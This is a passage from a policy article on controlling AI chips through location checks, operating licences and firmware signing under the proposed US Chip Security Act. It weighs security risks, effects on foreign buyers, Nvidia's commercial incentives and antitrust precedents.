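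Google's older kind of control still covers the TPUs in its own cloud. Ashkenazi expected only a small part of the revenue from existing sales agreements to arrive in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, so Google has probably not yet delivered most of the systems it has agreed to sell. Analysts' forecasts of TPU sales in 2027 range from $62.5 billion to $99 billion. If they are roughly right, many TPUs will soon be in other companies' buildings. Google's position with those TPUs will be much more like Nvidia's, unless its contracts or software give it special control. Governments that want to restrict accelerators through the companies that make them will also have to deal with one more large maker.

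### Who should decide

A chip maker acting alone can move quickly, as Nvidia did when it cut its list of approved buyers in Asia. But a maker has a financial interest in the result and doesn't have to explain its decisions. Nvidia's 51% rule is reportedly unwritten, so a cloud company could lose its supply for breaking a rule it could never read. According to Martin, Nvidia itself says that Congress and the administration should decide which chips can go to "countries of concern" and in what quantities.

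Petrie also thinks makers shouldn't decide who gets an operating licence, partly because a maker might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. He would give the decision to one or more regulators, though he doesn't say which. The maker could still deliver the approved licences from its servers, so the regulators wouldn't have to build their own system.

A single government could make decisions under its existing laws, but other countries would have to trust it with their data centres. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence, which could reduce this problem. His main reason is security, since a thief who stole one regulator's key couldn't produce valid licences with that key alone.

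The number of signatures a licence needs also determines how many regulators it takes to stop the chips. If six of nine regulators had to sign, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence, but any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, a single country could stop them. Supporters of a pause might like a rule that makes halting this easy, but a company spending billions of dollars on a data centre probably wouldn't.

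Splitting the regulators' key isn't enough if the maker still controls the firmware. In Petrie's design, the firmware specifies which regulators the chip trusts, and the maker signs the firmware. The maker could therefore release a version that trusted somebody else, perhaps because its own government had ordered it to. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an international body, or a group of trusted countries, authorise firmware updates. To enforce this, the chip would have to reject any update that the body or group hadn't signed, and the maker would need to build in this check before selling the chip.

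Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose sharing control over finished models. In their version of "model locking", chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and several parties might have to agree before anyone could release the model. The developer could still use the model inside its own secure system, so locking would prevent theft and hasty releases but not misuse by the developer.

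If the conditions were published, owners would know in advance how they could lose their licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a numerical limit on computation, which an expert panel would revise regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can change such thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. O'Gara and colleagues want safeguards on who can see the information that chips report and what they may do with it, because governments could otherwise use the system for surveillance. They also envisage rules "agreed by democratic nations". This would exclude China, and the agreement would be of little use without China.

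Appeals and time limits have received much less attention. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause as temporary, but don't say when it would end or how an owner could challenge a refusal. US export regulations let a company appeal against a BIS decision, but require an answer only within a reasonable time. An appeal that took several weeks would be far too slow for an owner whose operating licences lasted six days. If 10,000 accelerators normally rented for $2 an hour each, the owner would lose $480,000 for every day they stood idle. An authority could issue short emergency licences while it considered an appeal, but in a real emergency it would probably refuse, because a licence would let the training run continue.

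## What are the arguments against using these levers?

An authority that could stop accelerators by refusing operating licences would be an obvious target for hackers and hostile governments. Critics make a similar argument against milder measures, including the Chip Security Act's location checks, which couldn't stop a chip.

### Kill switches and the Clipper chip

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia had to deny that its chips contained a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable them remotely. China's internet regulator had claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip. The regulator doesn't appear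 to have published any evidence. But Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported soon afterward that a senior US official had confirmed the US government was discussing software or physical changes to make chips easier to track.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a kill switch in the hardware would be a flaw that owners could never remove, and that an attacker who learned to use it could disable chips everywhere. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He also listed machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, from CT scanners to air-traffic radar.

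Reber's argument works best against a secret switch, because outside experts can't test something they don't know about. Petrie's operating licences would be public, and customers would know about them before buying, as they do with Nvidia's vGPU software, which slows down without a valid licence. The proposals also mostly concern powerful data-centre accelerators, not the GPU in a CT scanner. Still, a publicly known lock can also have flaws, and a hospital might rely on H100s in a distant data centre.

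Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes encryption backdoors, says that an AT&T researcher found a flaw in 1994 that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

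The researcher, Matt Blaze, had actually found a way for callers to keep investigators out. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked the block using a number only 16 bits long. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the chip's encryption without giving investigators anything useful. Clipper also failed commercially. The Center counts only one commercial phone that included it. The case is therefore better evidence that people will evade or refuse to buy a controlled product than that outsiders will take over its controls.

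Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it. CAIS Action Fund points out that a delay check can run separately from the customer's work, without reading any data or slowing the chip. This is a good answer to the fear of a remote shutdown, but the group also says the chip's owner controls the checking software, and a smuggler with that control would turn it off. Reber also defended optional features that users control, but Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States.

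Even a system that only reports locations creates information worth stealing. The Center warns that because makers sell the same chips at home and abroad, a flaw could reveal the location of chips in American military and government systems. CAIS Action Fund replies that operators already record more revealing data, such as power use, which can show when a company is training a model. It also claims that a delay check can locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. Network delays would often make the result less precise.

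Some critics worry more about what a tracking requirement could lead to. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that technology policy experts feared more intrusive controls on chips. Their fear has some basis, because the Senate's first version of the bill told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function. The Center concluded that makers would in effect have to install a kill switch, but that overstates the bill, which only ordered a study. Still, Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he still plans to propose operating licences.

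Congress would have to pass another law to require locks, but the technical step might be smaller. If owners already had to install location-checking firmware and keep it updated, a maker could add a lock in a later version.

### Stolen keys and faulty updates

Makers already sign their firmware, so the theft of a signing key would be dangerous even if governments required nothing new. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and published two certificates the company had used to sign Windows drivers. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to disguise malware. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining, so the restriction had helped make the company a target.

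Those certificates couldn't sign the firmware in Nvidia's chips. A stolen firmware key would be harder to deal with, because each chip permanently stores a record of which key to trust. A maker can prepare for this by building in several keys and a way to cancel one, but the cancellation still has to reach every chip.

A valid signature would make a chip accept the false firmware, but the thief would still have to get it onto the server. That would require control of the host computer or of the channel through which the maker sends updates. An air-gapped cluster would therefore be relatively safe, unlike one whose owner installed every update automatically.

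A maker can do similar damage by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many computers still needed repair by hand. Data-centre operators can reduce this risk by testing new firmware on a few machines first. If a government ordered them to install an update quickly, they would have less time to test it.

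Operating licences would add another risk, because chips could stop without anyone intervening. Suppose 10,000 accelerators use six-day licences that expire at evenly spread times. If the issuer went offline and no chip had a spare licence, about 70 chips would stop every hour. If each chip held one spare, none would stop for at least six days, which would probably be long enough to repair the fault. But the spare licences would also let a developer keep running its chips for six more days when the authority was trying to stop it.

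| What goes wrong | Chips that only report their location | Chips that need operating licences |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's servers go offline | The location record has a gap | Chips stop when they have used up their stored licences |
| A thief gets the keys for signing licences | Nothing, since there are no licences | Holders of diverted chips can keep them running |
| An official wrongly suspects an owner | The owner faces an investigation but can keep working | The owner's chips may stop before the investigation ends |
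| The maker signs faulty firmware | Chips that install it may fail | Chips that install it may fail |

Someone who stole the keys that sign operating licences could use them to defeat the control, but not to shut down anyone's chips. The greater risk to lawful owners would be that the authority stopped issuing licences because of an attack, a mistake or a political order.

The system would also have to last as long as the chips. The Center points out that security teams already struggle with products their makers no longer maintain, and that old chips could keep the flaws of an early tracking or licensing design. Once a maker stopped supporting a chip, someone would have to keep issuing licences and fixing the system, or shut down chips that still worked.

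### Can makers do what the law would require?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its president, John Neuffer, argued in Dataquest India's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* that rushing to require complex and unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips. The version of the bill that the House committee approved later that month also allows periodic audits, which need nothing new on the chip, but the association might still be right about signal-based checks.

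Nvidia made a similar case privately in 2025, telling congressional staff that makers couldn't build a way to locate their chips without entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool it anyway. This account comes from former staff members who spoke to the news site Semafor, as summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, which it had been demonstrating privately for months, and one former staff member accused the company of lying.

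Foster's account supports the same conclusion. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that, in technical discussions about the bill, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America. Foster is a physicist who has designed computer chips, so he was well placed to understand a technical answer, but he also wants the bill to pass. The remark may not mean much anyway, because a company could comply with the bill through inspections.

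Researchers have run delay checks on H100s, and two people told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips. Both examples are better evidence than Foster's recollection, but neither shows that the method would work against smugglers with stolen keys or altered software. Google was tracking machines in its own data centres, where nobody was trying to deceive it. Nvidia told congressional staff that location checks would be easy to fool, and it may have been right about some designs, even if it was wrong to call the whole idea impossible.

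Trade associations want proof that location checks work "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can produce that proof without first deploying the checks widely. BIS could avoid the problem by starting with one country or one generation of chips and publishing the error rate.

The number of false alarms would matter because BIS has few staff. If an authority checked a million chips a day and one check in 100,000 wrongly failed, it would get ten false alarms a day, or more than 3,600 a year. Many would disappear if the landmark repeated the check, because network congestion usually clears. A chip that had been moved from Singapore to Shanghai would keep failing, because it could never respond as fast as one still in Singapore. Staff would then need to look only at chips that failed repeatedly.

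The Center says it is harder to establish who owns a chip than where it is. A chip that is really in Singapore may belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. To tell them apart, BIS would need records like those its November rule makes sellers collect, which are much easier to falsify than a location check based on the speed of light.

### Would foreign buyers turn elsewhere?

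A buyer in Brazil or Saudi Arabia may worry less about what a location check does today than about what the US government might later order the chip maker to do. In Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade group, argues that Chinese companies would market their chips as "tracking-free". He says that some countries want to replace American software with open-source programs, and that others have banned government use of certain American software products. He calls the fears behind these moves unfounded but thinks a tracking law would make them worse. He does not object to companies checking locations for commercial reasons.

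Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the three chip bills before Congress could also hurt AMD, as well as Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres abroad. Industry executives predict that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals of every kind. They have an interest in saying so, but some supporters might well gain business from the tracking bill. Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) describes backing from companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology.

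How many buyers would leave depends on how likely they think a cut-off is and how much it would cost them. Suppose a data centre with Nvidia's chips costs $1 billion and an equally powerful one with a Chinese maker's chips costs $1.3 billion. If a cut-off would make the first one worthless, a buyer interested only in money should switch if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30%. If a cut-off would end only Nvidia's support and reduce the data centre's value by $200 million, switching wouldn't pay even if the cut-off were certain. A tracking requirement should therefore drive away far fewer buyers than operating licences would, unless buyers expect tracking to lead to licences. A government might also pay extra for independence.

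US policy has given buyers reason to worry. In early April 2025 the Trump administration paused planned restrictions on the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, according to KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Within days it required export licences for the H20 anyway, and in July it said it would grant them. A customer building a data centre to last five years can't easily plan around such changes.

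China has moved furthest from Nvidia, but that is little evidence of how tracking affects demand. American export bans had kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country since 2022. KIOS reported that Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025 because they expected a ban on those too. The Chip Security Act hadn't yet been introduced in Congress, so it can't have caused those purchases.

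China's regulator mentioned American tracking plans when it questioned Nvidia that July. But China also had an industrial reason to discourage purchases, since every H20 a Chinese company bought was a lost sale for Huawei or another domestic maker. When China let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s in January 2026, it was trying to balance its need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. If China's government had believed that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch, it would have had good reason to forbid those purchases.

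The Standard reported that Nvidia's revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026. No law then required chips to report their location, so the export bans and China's industrial policy probably account for most of the lost business. The levers may still have contributed, because the customer checks and other security conditions that the US attached to H200 exports had delayed shipments.

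A buyer who wants to leave Nvidia also needs another supplier. Chip industry historian Chris Miller told KIOS in 2025 that the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules, was still better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips. Transformer judged that year that Huawei was far behind its American rivals in quality and scale, though it noted reports that China aimed to triple its output of AI chips in 2026. Huawei has also had trouble getting chips made. It allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

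Software is another obstacle. In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would make CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, open source. That would let outside programmers adapt and repair it, but a customer with years of CUDA programs would still have to convert and test them. The buyer would also depend on Huawei's firmware instead of Nvidia's, and China's government could pressure Huawei just as the US government can pressure Nvidia.

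AMD's programming platform, ROCm, is largely open source and works with PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's conditions can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by buying some AMD chips. But it can't avoid US government control this way, because AMD is an American company under the same export rules, its firmware is closed, and the Chip Security Act would also cover its most powerful accelerators.

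Flynn proposes giving BIS more money and staff instead of requiring companies to track their chips. This wouldn't alarm foreign buyers as much, and BIS clearly needs the help. KIOS reported that the bureau had lost senior officials in early 2025 and that staff shortages were delaying new rules. But more inspectors would still have to know which data centres to visit, and location checks could help them choose.

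### Safety as a cover for a maker's interests

Nvidia cited reliability when it banned gaming cards from data centres, but it also stood to charge those customers more. A chip maker could likewise use security rules for commercial ends. It might refuse to supply a cloud company on security grounds when it actually objected to the company buying AMD's chips as well, or it might declare that only its own monitoring software was secure enough. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done either, but customers would struggle to prove it if the rules were unwritten.

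Monitoring could also help a maker negotiate. If Nvidia could see that a neocloud's chips were busy all day, it would know the neocloud needed more chips and might charge it a higher price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* notes that Nvidia also finances some of the businesses that depend on its chips. Nvidia might be tempted to treat a company that owed it money more leniently than that company's competitors.

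Competition law offers some protection. Nvidia sells 80–90% of the chips used to train AI, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1, which also reports that the US Justice Department issued a subpoena in an antitrust investigation in September 2024. Nvidia said at the time that it had not received one. No competition authority appears to have ruled that Nvidia abused its customers' dependence on CUDA. US law allows a company to win a large market share with better products, but it forbids a monopolist to keep its position by unfairly excluding rivals.

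The most relevant precedent is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak had stopped selling photocopier parts to independent repair firms, which made it hard for them to compete for the servicing of its machines. The US Supreme Court let the firms' case go ahead, reasoning that owners of expensive machines might put up with high repair prices rather than replace them, even if Kodak faced competition when it sold new ones. Owners of thousands of accelerators are in a similar position. But a court would probably treat a refusal to service diverted chips differently, because the export regulations require the refusal.

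A real security benefit can also help a maker defend a restriction. Apple doesn't let other companies run ordinary app stores on iPhones in the United States, and it argued in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that this restriction protected users' security and privacy. A federal appeals court accepted that reason as legitimate and rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. Nvidia could make a similar argument for compulsory monitoring, particularly if BIS had encouraged the monitoring.

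Right-to-repair campaigners argue that people who own a machine should be able to fix it themselves or choose who does. They want makers to supply parts, manuals and diagnostic software to owners and independent repairers. Several US states have passed such laws, but they mostly cover consumer products and farm machinery, not data-centre equipment. A similar law for accelerators would help a lawful owner in Brazil whose supplier had wrongly cut off its support. It would also help the repair shops in Shenzhen, because manuals and diagnostic software are easy to copy. A legislature could require makers to supply only registered repairers, but it would have to expect leaks.

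Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show how little outsiders can check when a maker polices its own customers. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list by June 2025, according to a government statement quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). But Freedom Bunker reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, worth about $787 million. The processors may have come through a server builder or another intermediary. Freedom Bunker also cites a Bloomberg report that the figure Nvidia gave the government for its sales to Megaspeed was about 50,000 chips too low. Nvidia says its contacts with officials were meant to provide information and help stop illegal shipments.

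Makers also try to influence public rules. According to Semafor's sources, Nvidia's general counsel told officials in January 2026 that a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping H200s to China would kill the deal. Nvidia also wanted vetting of large buyers to start at tens of thousands of chips instead of a few thousand. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss such conditions with companies and four government departments approve the final versions. Its published rule does require sellers to list certain remote customers.

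Critics of private power might therefore prefer a law to a chip maker's own policy. Customers and rivals can read a published rule, challenge it in court and ask Congress to change it. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026), the Republican who introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, would require the Commerce Department to start by assessing possible mechanisms in "robust consultation with the public". Cloud companies would have had no similar chance to comment on Nvidia's 51% rule, which was reportedly unwritten.

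A law could still favour the largest maker. IAPS's upper estimate for running landmark servers was $12.5 million a year. That is trivial for Nvidia, but it would take a quarter of the revenue of a new chip company with annual sales of $50 million. The government could solve this by running a single network of landmarks that all makers share.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers the fear of surveillance by emphasising that companies would do the checking and keep the data, notifying the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would leave the chip maker to decide which evidence was credible, including evidence about its best customers. If BIS received all the records directly, Nvidia would have less room to protect those customers, but the US government would know much more about data centres in other countries, which many foreign buyers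 fear.
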